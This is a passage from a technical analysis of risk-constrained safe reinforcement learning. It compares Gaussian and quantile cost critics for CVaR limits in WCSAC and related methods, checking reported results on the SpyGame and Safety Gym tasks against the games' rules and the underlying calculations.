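Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint applies to starting states while the loss uses states sampled from the replay buffer. They consider this substitution valid when discounting is strong or episodes are very long, because each visited state can then count as a starting state. They report that it also works well in practice outside these conditions. But long episodes don't help when every state in an episode shares the same layout. The substitution is common in other methods. *SafeRL-Kit* states its constraint for starting states and then trains on replay data, and so do Liu and colleagues.

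The replay buffer causes another mismatch because it contains states that earlier policies visited. If those policies often took the agent close to hazards, the batch contains many dangerous states that the current policy would avoid, and the average may be too high. Yang and colleagues expect this effect to fade as training continues.

The mismatch also makes the critic harder to check. Liu and colleagues estimate their cost critic's offset by subtracting the measured discounted cost of recent episodes from the average prediction over a batch. They caution that the two averages involve different states and amounts of remaining time, so the correction is only heuristic. In the two-layout example, a similar comparison between the average CVaR of 10 and an episode CVaR of 100 would show a gap of 90, even though every prediction is correct.

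### Converting the budget

Yang and colleagues convert the episode budget d into the discounted one that the critic's predictions require with

d_γ = d × (1 − γᵀ) / ((1 − γ) T),

for an episode of T steps. This is the discounted cost, seen from the first step, of a policy that spreads a total of d evenly over the episode. For d = 25, γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, it gives 2.5.

An error of 1 in the critic's output then corresponds to an error of 10 in episode cost. A critic that is off by 0.5 changes the effective episode budget by 5, or a fifth, even though it looks accurate.

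The journal paper acknowledges that assuming evenly spread costs is unrealistic, since agents often incur no costs early in an episode. The timing of costs strongly affects their discounted total, measured from the first step. Twenty-five consecutive costly steps at the start of an episode total 22.2, nearly nine times the converted budget, while the same 25 steps at the end total about 0.001.

Yang and colleagues argue that the conversion is still roughly correct because the algorithm considers the future from every state in the buffer. Their argument largely holds for mean costs. A cost at step t appears in the predictions for all the steps before it, with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, which add up to almost 100 when t is large. Each unit of cost therefore adds about 0.1 to the average over 1,000 states. The 25 costly steps at the end add about 2.5, which matches the converted budget.

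The average understates costs near the start of an episode, because few states come before them. Twenty-five costly steps at the beginning contribute only 0.30 to the average, although they add as much to the episode's cost as they would later. So an agent that starts next to a hazard could exceed its budget several times over without raising λ.

For CVaR, the outcome depends on how the risk is spread over time. Suppose the accident in the speed example can only happen halfway through the episode, such as at a crossing. A state k steps before the crossing has a Gaussian estimate of 62.65v × γᵏ, and states after the crossing have an estimate of 0. The average over the episode is about 6.2v, which reaches the converted budget of 2.5 at a speed of 0.40. The discounted loop settles at the same unsafe speed as the undiscounted calculation, while an accurate quantile critic would again settle at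 about 0.25.

If the accident can instead happen at any step, with a probability of 0.01% per step, the expected number of accidents over 1,000 steps is still 0.1 and the true CVaR over episodes is still 100v. But the discounted critic effectively covers only the next hundred steps or so, and the chance of an accident in that window is only about 1% from any one state. At that probability the Gaussian estimate is too high, at 13.4v, where an accurate quantile critic would estimate 10v. Training with the Gaussian estimate therefore settles at a speed of 0.19 (if the critic ignores the time limit), where the true CVaR is 19. With the quantile critic, it would settle at the correct speed of 0.25.

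A policy trained with a Gaussian critic drives too fast if the danger lies at one known place and too slowly if it is spread over the whole route, even when the budget and the expected number of accidents are the same. This difference cannot be predicted from the shape of the episode cost distribution alone, since it is almost the same in both cases.

The conversion can also cause errors with a quantile critic. If violations are independent and occur on 1% of steps, the discounted CVaR at α = 0.1 is 2.46, just within the converted budget. The corresponding episode CVaR is only about 16, because chance variations average out better over 1,000 steps than over a hundred. A limit on episode CVaR would allow an average of about 17 violations per episode, but the accurate discounted critic allows only about 10 and the Gaussian critic nearly 12. The Gaussian critic is slightly closer to the intended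 limit because its underestimate partly offsets the error from the conversion.

### When the estimate is too high

The equilibrium argument also applies when the formula overestimates CVaR. The estimate still settles at the budget, so the true CVaR ends up below the budget and the agent gives up reward unnecessarily.

Suppose accidents in the original speed example are ten times rarer and ten times worse, so one episode in a hundred costs 1,000v. The true CVaR at α = 0.1 is still 100v, and the highest safe speed is still 0.25. But the Gaussian estimate is now 185v, and training settles at a speed of 0.135. The agent earns 37 instead of 50, and its true CVaR is 13.5, just over half the budget.

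Wu and colleagues describe what generally happens when cost estimates are deliberately too high. Any policy whose inflated estimate is within the limit also has a true cost within the limit, but some policies that meet the true limit are excluded, so the actor has fewer to choose from and may miss the best one. The loss is small if a slightly slower policy earns almost as much reward, but large if the task can't be done within the reduced budget.

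In that case λ may keep rising. When the agent can't avoid some cost and the formula's estimate for even the safest useful policy exceeds the budget, the penalty eventually outweighs any reward. The agent may then stand still, if this is safe, or take whichever action has the lowest estimate. The maze agent took neither path, which is one possible result of excessive caution.

When estimation errors come from a lack of data, overestimates can also last longer than underestimates. An agent that avoids an action because it overestimates the cost collects no new evidence about that action, but it will soon try an action it wrongly considers safe.

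## What the experiments show

Yang and colleagues tested both versions of WCSAC in a toy game and three robot navigation tasks. WCSAC-GS exceeded its limit in the variant of the game with a non-Gaussian cost and in the two harder navigation tasks, while WCSAC-IQN met its limit in all of them. The Gaussian shape probably explains little of these failures, although Yang and colleagues attribute them largely to the normal distribution's poor fit. Under the game's published rules, a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance would overestimate CVaR at low α, and in the navigation tasks WCSAC-GS also failed when it limited only the mean.

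### The SpyGame

In the SpyGame, an agency sends a spy on up to 100 missions. For each mission the spy chooses a level of risk a between 0 and 1, gathers information (the reward) and leaves traces (the cost). Both are random:

- The reward is uniform between −0.25 + a and 0.75 + a + 0.5a².
- The cost is uniform between 0.5a and 1.5a, so it averages a.

Yang and colleagues built two variants. In Spy-Unimodal, every spy completes 100 missions and the budget is 25. In Spy-Bimodal, a spy must retire after five missions unless the average reward so far exceeds 0.15, and the budget is 15. Spies who retire early accumulate very little cost, so the episode costs form two clusters.

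Each agent used small networks of two layers and 16 units and trained for 30,000 steps, or 300 full careers. Yang and colleagues then ran the final policies for 10,000 episodes. They repeated the experiment five times at each risk level.

With α = 1, which limits the mean, both critics came close to the budget in both variants. In Spy-Unimodal, both also met the limit at every other risk level, but they left more of the budget unused as α fell, WCSAC-GS more so than WCSAC-IQN.

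In Spy-Bimodal, WCSAC-IQN again met the limit at every α, although it too became more cautious as α fell. WCSAC-GS met it only for α between 0.7 and 1.0, and its violations grew as α fell further. Yang and colleagues conclude that the Gaussian approximation "cannot control the risk level in this domain".

Spy-Unimodal is a weak test of a tail estimate. If a spy always chooses the same a, the episode cost has a mean of 100a and a standard deviation of 2.9a. The CVaR at α = 0.1 is 105a, which is 5% above the mean, so an agent whose critic estimated only the mean would exceed the budget by only 5%.

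### Checking the explanation against the rules

The rules of Spy-Bimodal are simple enough that we can calculate what a Gaussian critic with the correct mean and variance would estimate. Early retirement is most common at a = 0, because a higher a raises every possible reward. At a = 0, the average of five rewards is at most 0.15 with probability 27/120, or 22.5%, so no policy can make more than that share of spies retire early, even if it changes a from mission to mission.

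At the risk levels that the budget allows, early retirement is much rarer. The highest constant a that meets the budget of 15 at α = 0.1 is about 0.143, and at that value only 2.8% of spies retire early. The others have an average cost of 14.3 with a standard deviation of 0.41. Early retirement barely affects the upper tail, but it raises the overall standard deviation to 2.27, which the Gaussian formula then multiplies:

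| α | True CVaR | Gaussian CVaR | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9 | 13.9 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 14.4 | 14.4 | about 0 |
| 0.7 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 4% high |
| 0.5 | 14.6 | 15.7 | 8% high |
| 0.1 | 15.0 | 17.9 | 19% high |

The Gaussian formula underestimates CVaR only for α between about 0.9 and 1, and by less than 2%. Below that range, it overestimates CVaR by more as α falls. In the experiment, the pattern was nearly the reverse, since WCSAC-GS was safe at high α and became less safe as α fell. If the mean and variance were exact, training at α = 0.1 would settle at a ≈ 0.114, where the true CVaR is 12, well within the budget.

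These figures are for a spy who has not yet faced the check. A spy who passes it has about 95 missions left, and their costs are independent, so the total remaining cost is almost exactly normal. Assuming a Gaussian shape would therefore not cause an underestimate of tail risk at low α in these states either.

The calculation assumes a constant action and the rules as printed. Yang and colleagues write that "a significant fraction of spies" retires early, which is hard to reconcile with 3%, so the game they ran may have differed from its description. But it would have to differ a great deal for the formula to be too low at α = 0.1. When costs form two tight clusters, that happens only if the high-cost cluster contains less than about a quarter of the episodes. More than about three-quarters of the spies would have to retire early, compared with a maximum of 22.5% under the printed rules.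 A policy that varies its action from state to state could produce other cost distributions, but there is no obvious reason it would produce a small group of very costly careers in this game.

### Other possible causes in the SpyGame

Errors in the learned variance are one possible explanation for the violations. The bias from the Wasserstein loss would not explain them, however, because in this game it raises the estimate. Just before the check, for instance, the clipped loss would make the learned standard deviation about 1.4 times the true one.

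The same bias might explain part of the excess caution in Spy-Unimodal, where the accumulated cost is nearly Gaussian. At the start of a career, the random cost of one mission can raise or lower the variance target by 100a², while the true variance is only 8.3a². If the code replaces negative targets with 0, the learned standard deviation is about 1.5 times the true one. This raises the estimated CVaR at α = 0.1 by about 2%, so it could explain only a small gap.

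A small error in the learned mean could make the critic underestimate the variance. At a = 0.143, a spy who has just passed the check has an expected remaining cost of 13.6 with a variance of 0.16. If the critic overestimates the current state's mean by 1% but gets the next state's mean right, the variance target drops by 3.7. Every possible target is then negative, so with clipping the learned variance is 0.

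If this happened in most states, the estimated CVaR would equal the mean at every α. Training would settle at a ≈ 0.153, with a mean cost of 15 and a true CVaR of 16.1 at α = 0.1. The violation would grow as α fell, as it did in the experiment. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same error would make WCSAC-GS unsafe in Spy-Unimodal, where it was too cautious. The error alone would also produce a violation of only about 1. With a constant action, a larger violation could occur only if the critic also underestimated the mean.

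The agent might also take more risk at the start of an episode. If the state includes the number of completed missions, the agent can choose a higher a for the first five to pass the check. At a = 0.4 every spy passes, because the lowest possible reward is 0.15. Five missions at 0.4 instead of 0.143 add about 1.3 to the episode cost, but costs at the start of an episode have little effect on the average that adjusts the safety weight. Only Spy-Bimodal creates this incentive. It also applies to WCSAC-IQN, although its growing caution at low α could have offset the extra cost.

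### Robot navigation

The navigation tasks come from Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments. In all three, a robot has to reach a target, and each unsafe contact costs 1:

- **StaticEnv** has one hazard and one goal, both fixed, and the robot starts from a random position. The budget is 8.
- **PointGoal** has several hazards and a fragile vase. The budget is 25.
- **CarButton** requires a car-like robot to press the right button while avoiding hazards, moving obstacles and the wrong buttons. The budget is 25.

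Yang and colleagues trained ten agents per method, for 1.5 million steps in StaticEnv and 4.5 million in the other two tasks. They then ran each final policy for 100 episodes, giving 1,000 test episodes per method and task. The CVaR at α = 0.5 is the average cost of the worst 500 episodes.

They ran WCSAC-GS and WCSAC-IQN at α = 1 and at α = 0.5. The comparison also included ordinary soft actor-critic (SAC), which ignores cost, and two methods that limit the mean, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. Each cell gives the return, the mean cost and the CVaR at α = 0.5:

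| Method | StaticEnv (budget 8) | PointGoal (budget 25) | CarButton (budget 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.87 / 18.5 / 19.1 | 28.9 / 62.8 / 71.6 | 21.4 / 201.1 / 247.1 |
| CPO | −0.63 / 9.3 / 14.7 | 21.5 / 43.0 / 50.4 | 3.6 / 80.2 / 116.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −0.76 / 6.3 / 8.9 | 17.8 / 24.5 / 30.1 | 0.5 / 26.2 / 35.1 |
| WCSAC-GS, α = 1 | 0.75 / 8.0 / 13.4 | 23.1 / 40.4 / 61.2 | 11.5 / 65.0 / 80.9 |
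| WCSAC-IQN, α = 1 | 0.46 / 7.8 / 9.6 | 15.5 / 23.4 / 28.7 | 1.4 / 24.0 / 32.3 |
| WCSAC-GS, α = 0.5 | 0.66 / 6.2 / 7.3 | 19.5 / 37.2 / 38.3 | 7.1 / 58.5 / 63.0 |
| WCSAC-IQN, α = 0.5 | 0.40 / 5.1 / 7.2 | 9.2 / 20.8 / 22.6 | 0.6 / 16.0 / 20.1 |

WCSAC-IQN kept its CVaR within the limit in all three tasks at both risk levels. At α = 0.5, WCSAC-GS did so only in StaticEnv, where it also got more reward than WCSAC-IQN. Its CVaR was about 1.5 times the limit in PointGoal and about 2.5 times the limit in CarButton.

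WCSAC-IQN was safer than SAC but had lower returns. At α = 0.5, its return was about a third of SAC's in PointGoal and only 3% of SAC's in CarButton. A robot that does almost nothing can also have a low cost, so the CarButton result is weak evidence that WCSAC-IQN estimates the tail accurately. In PointGoal, its CVaR of 22.6 was close to the budget, and it still did a useful part of the task.

### Why the tail shape can't explain the navigation results

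At α = 0.5, the mean cost of WCSAC-GS was 37.2 in PointGoal and 58.5 in CarButton, both above the budget of 25. A critic with an accurate mean would therefore have detected the violation whatever shape it assumed for the cost distribution.

The shape of the cost distribution can also cause only a small underestimate at α = 0.5, where the formula is at most 0.2 standard deviations too low. The measured costs give a tighter limit. Because the standardised tail mean is at most 1 at this level, the standard deviation must be at least as large as the gap between the mean and the CVaR, so the formula adds at least 80% of that gap to the mean. With the correct mean and variance of the episode costs, it would have given at least 38.1 in PointGoal, where the true CVaR was 38.3, and at least 62.1 in CarButton, where the true CVaR was 63.0.

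WCSAC-GS also failed at α = 1, where it is the same as SAC-Lagrangian and the learned variance has no effect on the constraint. Its mean cost was 40.4 in PointGoal and 65.0 in CarButton, while WCSAC-IQN at α = 1 kept the mean just below 25 in both tasks. The difference in mean cost between the two critics hardly depended on whether the tail was part of the limit:

| Task | Extra mean cost of WCSAC-GS at α = 1 | Extra mean cost of WCSAC-GS at α = 0.5 |
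|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 17.0 | 16.4 |
| CarButton | 41.0 | 42.6 |

The quantile critic helped even at α = 1, where the algorithm uses only the average of its quantiles. This suggests that the Gaussian tail was not the main problem, because the difference between the critics should then have been small at α = 1 and much larger at α = 0.5. The quantile critic has a different network and loss function, and either could make its estimate of the mean more accurate or simply higher.

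CPO, which has no Gaussian critic, also failed to meet a limit on mean cost, and its mean costs were even higher than those of WCSAC-GS in both tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that approximation errors prevent CPO from meeting limits in environments this hard.

### Doubts about the reported tails

Some of the reported CVaR values look implausibly close to the means. At α = 0.5, CVaR exceeds the mean by the average distance of an episode's cost from the median. For WCSAC-GS at α = 0.5 in PointGoal, this distance is only about 1.1, even though the 1,000 episodes came from ten separately trained policies and the robot had to avoid several hazards.

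A spread this small implies that at least 90% of the episodes exceeded the budget. The median would have to be above 36, so any episode within the budget would be at least 11 below it. If more than about 10% of episodes were within the budget, the average distance from the median would exceed 1.1. This seems hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' description of these policies, which they say "still generate some unsafe trajectories" but are much less likely to do so than the other versions they compare.

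The 2021 WCSAC paper gives another reason for doubt. In it, Yang and colleagues tested SAC in an environment also called StaticEnv and found a mean cost of 21.7 and a CVaR at α = 0.5 of 42.8, so about half of the runs had almost no cost. The journal paper reports a similar mean of 18.5, but a CVaR of only 19.1. Details of the environment may have changed between the papers. Averaging costs over several episodes before selecting the worst half would also produce such small gaps between the mean and CVaR, although the journal paper describes averaging the worst 500 individual runs.

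If the true CVaRs were higher, the formula could have underestimated tail risk by more than the calculation above allows. But this would not change the mean costs, which exceeded the budget on their own, or the failure at α = 1.

### Safety weights that settled too low

Yang and colleagues also recorded the safety weights during training. In StaticEnv, all four versions of WCSAC behaved similarly. In PointGoal and CarButton, the weights of WCSAC-GS quickly settled at a small value for both risk levels, although its policies were still unsafe. The weights of WCSAC-IQN changed drastically early in training, and its policies eventually became safe.

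Yang and colleagues infer that the algorithm treated the unsafe policies as safe because its estimate of "CVaR or expectation" had converged below the limit. This explanation is consistent with the update rule for the weight.

The converted budget, which is 2.5 for these tasks, gives a rough estimate of the size of the error. If costs are spread evenly over an episode, a mean episode cost of 37.2 corresponds to an average discounted cost of 3.4 to 3.7, depending on whether the critic accounts for the time limit. An average estimate of 2.5 or less would then be at least a quarter too low. In CarButton, the estimate would be less than half the true mean. Wu and colleagues found similar underestimates with SAC-Lagrangian.

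The implied error would be smaller if agents incurred costs early in an episode, but they often don't. WCSAC-GS and WCSAC-IQN both used the conversion, so it alone cannot explain why only WCSAC-GS failed.

The journal paper's conclusion gives a different reason, that the safety weight of WCSAC-GS adapts too slowly to reflect the current policy. A slow weight would normally keep rising instead of settling. However, the softplus function that keeps the weight positive is very flat near zero, so a weight that fell almost to zero early in training may recover extremely slowly. The critic's estimate could then be above the budget for a long time with little visible effect. Comparing the critic's average estimate with the converted budget during training would show which explanation is right.

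Yang and colleagues also suggest that quantile regression improves exploration and avoids overfitting. They present this as a hypothesis in the journal paper, but in the extended abstract they state it as the reason for WCSAC-IQN's better safety in PointGoal. If true, it would help explain the results at α = 1, which the Gaussian shape cannot explain, but they don't test it separately in either paper.

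### Tasks where the Gaussian critic was safe

The 2021 paper, which tested only the Gaussian critic, reports better results. Yang and colleagues trained three agents per setting with a budget of 15 and tested them in 300 runs of StaticEnv:

| Method | Return | Mean cost | CVaR at its own α | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian (α = 1) | 0.27 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 141.8 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 31.4 |
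| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | −0.43 | 1.4 | 14.3 | 14.3 |

Every version met its own limit, and a smaller α reduced the average cost of the worst tenth of runs from 141.8 to 14.3. At α = 0.1, this average (the CVaR) was ten times the mean over all runs, so practically all of the cost fell in the worst 30 runs. The cost distribution was therefore very skewed, but the Gaussian critic still met its limit.

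This is good evidence that a Gaussian critic can make an agent safer, but not that its estimates were accurate. The versions with α = 0.9 and α = 0.5 used less than a third of the budget, which suggests either that their estimates were too high or that something else kept the agents cautious. The version with α = 0.1 came close to the budget, but it had the lowest return of any method tested except a random policy.

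The paper also includes DynamicEnv, where the positions of the goal and the hazards change between episodes. SAC-Lagrangian and all three versions of WCSAC brought the average cost during training below the limit, although the paper gives no CVaR for this task. In PointGoal, a similar navigation task in the journal paper, the same two methods failed to meet even the mean limit. So changing the hazards' positions between episodes is not enough to make a Gaussian critic fail. Differences in the tasks, the budgets (15 and 25) and the training settings could all have contributed to the different results.

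### Simulated walking and running robots

Later papers often use WCSAC as a baseline, but the name alone doesn't identify the critic. McCarthy and colleagues describe WCSAC as using an implicit quantile network, so their comparisons with it, including the maze agent that took neither path, are not evidence about the Gaussian approximation.

Tetteh and Fleming, by contrast, built WCSAC with a Gaussian critic and tested it on four simulated robots with a speed limit. They used α = 0.1, a fixed safety weight of 5 and three training runs per robot, and measured the CVaR over 100 complete episodes. They compared it with their own OQ-SAC, which uses a quantile critic and had five training runs on Walker2d. The values are averages over training runs, with standard deviations, and the budget is 25:

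| Robot | WCSAC return | WCSAC CVaR | OQ-SAC return | OQ-SAC CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,756 ± 87 | 0 | 2,868 ± 46 | 0 |
| Ant | −683 ± 230 | 4.5 ± 3.7 | 2,656 ± 329 | 0.9 ± 0.6 |
| Walker2d | 481 ± 64 | 34.3 ± 21.8 | 1,617 ± 949 | 10.7 ± 10.1 |
| Hopper | 1,016 ± 391 | 179.8 ± 165.7 | 877 ± 556 | 1.0 ± 1.3 |

WCSAC's CVaR was within the budget in every run on HalfCheetah and Ant, but not on Walker2d or Hopper. WCSAC succeeded on HalfCheetah, with no cost in the worst tenth of episodes and a return close to OQ-SAC's. On Ant, the robot was safe but did not do the task well, as its negative return shows. On Hopper, the average cost in the worst tenth of episodes was about seven times the budget and varied greatly between runs.

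These failures don't show that the Gaussian critic underestimated the CVaR. With a fixed safety weight, the algorithm never compares its estimate with the budget, so even a perfect estimate could lead to an unsafe policy if the weight is too low. An underestimate also weakens the penalty, but for non-negative costs the Gaussian formula with an exact mean and variance is at most 37% too low at α = 0.1. An error that large has the same effect as lowering the weight from 5 to about 3.1. By comparison, OQ-SAC used weights of 20 to 30 on these robots.

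Tetteh and Fleming also tested a variant of OQ-SAC that averages all the predicted quantiles, so it penalises only the mean cost. On Hopper, this variant had a CVaR of 0.5 and a return of 1,246, both better than full OQ-SAC's. Safety on this robot therefore did not require an accurate model of the tail.

The difference in weights might explain this result. The mean-cost variant subtracted 30 times the expected cost, while WCSAC subtracted 5 times the expected cost plus about 8.8 (5 × 1.755) times the standard deviation. The mean-cost variant therefore had the stronger penalty unless the standard deviation was more than about 2.8 times the mean. If violations were independent and occurred on 1% of steps, the standard deviation of the discounted cost would be only 0.7 times the mean.

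OQ-SAC also differs from WCSAC in using several critics at once, exploring more optimistically, penalising the worst 25% of predicted costs instead of the worst 10%, and training more often on steps with high costs. The comparison therefore shows that one complete method did better than another on some robots, but not which difference mattered. On the harder navigation tasks, none of the versions that Tetteh and Fleming tested brought the CVaR at α = 0.1 within the budget, so a quantile critic was not enough there.

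### Separating the shape from other errors

None of these experiments changes only the assumed distribution. In the journal paper, WCSAC-GS and WCSAC-IQN also differ in their networks and loss functions, and the results at α = 1 show that these differences matter on their own.

A cleaner experiment would train the same quantile critic in two groups. One group would average the upper quantiles to get the CVaR. The other would calculate the mean and variance of all the quantiles and put them into the Gaussian formula. The networks, loss function and safety-weight rule would be identical, so a consistent difference between the final policies would come from the Gaussian shape. A third group with WCSAC-GS's separate mean and variance networks would show how much learning the mean and variance directly adds to the error.

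Even a perfect experiment might find no difference at α = 0.5. The shape of the cost distribution can matter much more at α = 0.1, where the experiment could include one task in which accidents happen in about 10% of episodes and another in which they happen in about 1%. If the shape causes the difference, the Gaussian group should exceed the budget in the first task and be too cautious in the second.

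## Replacing or correcting the Gaussian

A quantile critic does not assume a normal distribution, but it has its own errors, some of which also make risk look too low. Simpler corrections keep the learned mean and variance and change only the formula that converts them into a CVaR. Another option is to leave the critic unchanged and set the safety weight from measured episode costs. Tetteh and Fleming combined several of these ideas on navigation tasks with many hazards, but tail costs still stayed far above the budget.

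### How a quantile critic learns

A quantile critic takes a state s, an action a and a fraction u between 0 and 1, and predicts the u-quantile of the cost-return, Z_u(s, a). Yang and colleagues use an implicit quantile network (IQN), which draws new fractions at random for every update. Other quantile critics fix the fractions in advance.

Each update starts from a stored step with cost c and next state s′. The policy picks a next action a′, the algorithm draws a second fraction u′, and the target is

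y = c + γ Z_{u′}(s′, a′).

The prediction error is δ = y − Z_u(s, a). The quantile loss is u × δ when the target y lies above the prediction and (1 − u) × |δ| when it lies below. For u = 0.95, the loss for predicting too little is therefore 19 times the loss for predicting too much by the same amount.

This asymmetry makes the prediction settle at the u-quantile. A small increase in the prediction reduces the expected loss at a rate of u times the probability that the target is higher, and increases it at a rate of (1 − u) times the probability that the target is lower. The two rates are equal when the target is lower with probability u, which is the definition of the u-quantile.

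For the 90/10 policy, the target is 100 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. At u = 0.95, the upward pull is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 and the downward pull is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, so the prediction rises to 100. At u = 0.85, the downward pull is stronger and the prediction falls to 0. Each update uses only one successor, as in the Gaussian critic, but the pulls average correctly over successors because the quantile loss has no square root to bias them.

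To get the CVaR, the critic averages its predictions over fractions from the worst share:

CVaR_α ≈ (1/N) Σ Z_u(s, a), with N fractions u drawn between 1 − α and 1.

For the 90/10 policy at α = 0.1, every such prediction is 100, so the estimate is exact.

### Errors of the quantile critic

In practice, these critics replace |δ| with the Huber loss, which is δ²/2 for errors smaller than a threshold κ and grows linearly beyond it. This smooths the gradient near zero but moves the minimum away from the true quantile. If κ is larger than every error, the network learns expectiles, which are averages that weight the values above and below them unequally.

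The size of this bias depends on how large the costs are compared with κ. With κ = 1 and an accident that happens with probability 0.1, the learned CVaR at α = 0.1 is 99.5 if the accident costs 100, 2.02 (19% low) if it costs 2.5, and 0.70 (30% low) if it costs 1. The Gaussian formula is 37% low in all three cases. Costs as small as 1 or 2.5 are realistic, because an episode budget of 25 converts to a discounted budget of only 2.5 in the usual benchmarks. Scaling up all costs and the budget by the same factor, or lowering κ, removes most of the bias.

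For rarer accidents, the Huber loss can make the estimate too high. If an accident has a cost of 1 and a probability of 1%, the true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.10. The Gaussian formula gives 0.18, and the value learned with the Huber loss at κ = 1 is 0.24.

A fixed set of quantiles can instead miss rare accidents. Tetteh and Fleming use 16 evenly spaced quantiles in each cost critic of OQ-SAC, with the highest at u = 0.969. With an exact quantile loss, an accident with a probability below 3.1% then leaves all 16 predictions at zero. With 32 quantiles, the limit is 1.6%. If one episode in a hundred has a cost of 100 and the rest have none, either critic estimates a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.1, while the true value is 10 and the Gaussian formula gives 18. The predictions can still rise above zero closer to the hazard, where an accident is more likely, but by then it may be too late to avoid one.

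The grid also cuts off smooth tails. For an exponential cost with a mean of 1, the top four of 32 quantiles average 3.00, while the true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 3.30. At α = 0.01, only the top quantile remains, and its value of 4.16 is 26% below the true 5.61, which is only a little better than the Gaussian formula's 35% underestimate.

An implicit quantile network can estimate the quantile at any fraction between 0 and 1, but it gets little training in the far tail. If an update draws 32 fractions uniformly, about three fall in the top tenth, and only about one update in four includes any from the top hundredth. The costs that determine those quantiles are equally rare in the data.

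One remedy is to train more often on costly steps, which gives the critic more data about the tail. In Tetteh and Fleming's quantile critics, a quarter of each batch comes from the 10% of stored steps with the highest cost. Those steps then make up 32.5% of the training data instead of 10%. Unless the loss corrects for this sampling, the critic overestimates how often accidents happen. If an action leads to a costly step 10% of the time, and all the costly steps in the buffer belong to that top 10%, the critic learns a probability of 32.5%.

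Quantile critics can also become too pessimistic as α falls. WCSAC-IQN left more of its budget unused at low α in the SpyGame, and the agent that took neither path in the maze used a quantile critic with α = 0.05. Noise in the targets is one possible cause, because quantile regression treats any spread in the targets as spread in the costs. If each step's target has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the accumulated error has a standard deviation of 0.71 at γ = 0.99. For a policy whose cost never varies, this would raise the estimated CVaR by about 0.6 at α = 0.5 and by about 1.2 at α = 0.1. The second increase is about half of a discounted budget of 2.5. The same noise would also inflate a Gaussian critic's variance. None of the measurements reported here separates the effect of target noise from other causes of pessimism.

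### How quantile errors limit the CVaR error

The bound by Keswani and colleagues applies to all of these errors together. Let e(u) be the true u-quantile minus the predicted one, and let δ now be the root mean square of e(u) over all fractions from 0 to 1. Then

|true CVaR − estimated CVaR| ≤ δ/√α.

The proof takes three steps. The CVaR error is the average of e(u) over the worst share, so its size is at most

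(1/α) ∫ |e(u)| du, with u running from 1 − α to 1.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this integral by √α times the square root of ∫ e(u)² du over the same range. The integral of e(u)² over all u is δ², so over this range it is at most δ². The resulting bound is (1/α) × √α × δ = δ/√α.

The proof doesn't depend on how the critic produced its quantiles, so the bound also covers a Gaussian critic. If the critic's mean is correct, its quantile errors average to zero, and the argument used to find the largest possible standardised tail mean gives a slightly tighter bound of δ√((1 − α)/α). At α = 1 this is 0, as it should be, while the general bound allows an error of δ.

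The factor 1/√α is 1.4 at α = 0.5, 3.2 at α = 0.1 and 10 at α = 0.01. It has to grow as α shrinks, because a critic can match 99% of the distribution and have all its error in the worst 1%. For smoother errors, the bound eventually becomes very loose. With a normal curve fitted to an exponential cost, the actual error is 39% of the bound at α = 0.1 and 12% at α = 0.0001.

In principle, a designer who knew δ could use the bound to set a safety margin, lowering the budget to d − δ/√α to be sure of meeting the original limit. At α = 0.1, the margin for a δ of 0.8 would use up a discounted budget of 2.5. Keswani and colleagues do not apply the margin, since computing δ requires the unknown true distribution. They argue that the error is small because the critic's training loss quickly becomes low. This is weak evidence, because the loss compares the critic with targets built from its own predictions,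 so it can be low when both are wrong.

### Exploration and the form of the CVaR

A better critic does not help if the agent never finds the safe route. McCarthy and colleagues designed Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC) for this problem. It trains several quantile cost critics and treats their disagreement as a sign of missing data. While collecting data, the agent shifts its actions towards those that would have a high reward and a low tail cost if the critics' optimistic estimates were correct. The policy itself still trains on the usual CVaR penalty.

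In the maze, the cost limit is 5. The short path costs 2 without a guard and 20 with one, while the long path always costs 4. With a guard probability of 15%, the quantile version of WCSAC learned to take the long path in 6 of 10 training runs, and ORAC did so in all 10. With a probability of 10%, WCSAC did so in 3 runs and ORAC in 8.

In this maze, a Gaussian with the correct moments is enough to reject the short path, even though it gets the tail's exact shape wrong. With a guard probability of 10%, the path's true CVaR at α = 0.05 is 20. The Gaussian formula gives 15, which is a quarter too low but still three times the limit.

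McCarthy and colleagues also compared two ways to get a CVaR from a quantile critic. One averages the upper quantiles. The other uses an equivalent formula,

CVaR_α(C) = min over b of [ b + E[max(C − b, 0)]/α ],

which for a fixed b is an ordinary expectation. Their algorithm learns a good value of b along with the policy. They tested both on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, with 400-step episodes and a budget of 10. Each cell gives the return and the CVaR at α = 0.5:

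| Method | PointGoal1 | PointButton1 |
|---|---|---|
| WCSAC, average of upper quantiles | 34.9 / 14.3 | 16.2 / 25.8 |
| WCSAC, formula with b | 33.8 / 8.7 | 14.2 / 11.9 |
| ORAC, formula with b | 34.2 / 8.9 | 13.9 / 9.6 |

(The top row averages five training runs and the others ten.)

Changing the formula reduced the CVaR far more than changing the exploration did, although both versions of WCSAC model the whole distribution. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that the average of upper quantiles is harder to optimise because it is not linear in the distribution. The direction of error may also matter, because any b other than the best gives a value at or above the true CVaR, and a poorly chosen b therefore makes the agent more careful. For an exponential cost at α = 0.1, the best b gives 3.30 and b = 1 gives 4.68. The formula does not always help, since WCSAC never found the long path in the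 maze when using it.

### Correcting estimates that training pushes down

Training favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates, whatever the shape of the distribution. Li and colleagues counter this in Constrained Optimistic eXploration Q-learning (COX-Q) with truncated quantile critics. These pool and sort the quantiles predicted by several critics, then drop the lowest cost quantiles, which raises the cost estimate, and the highest reward quantiles.

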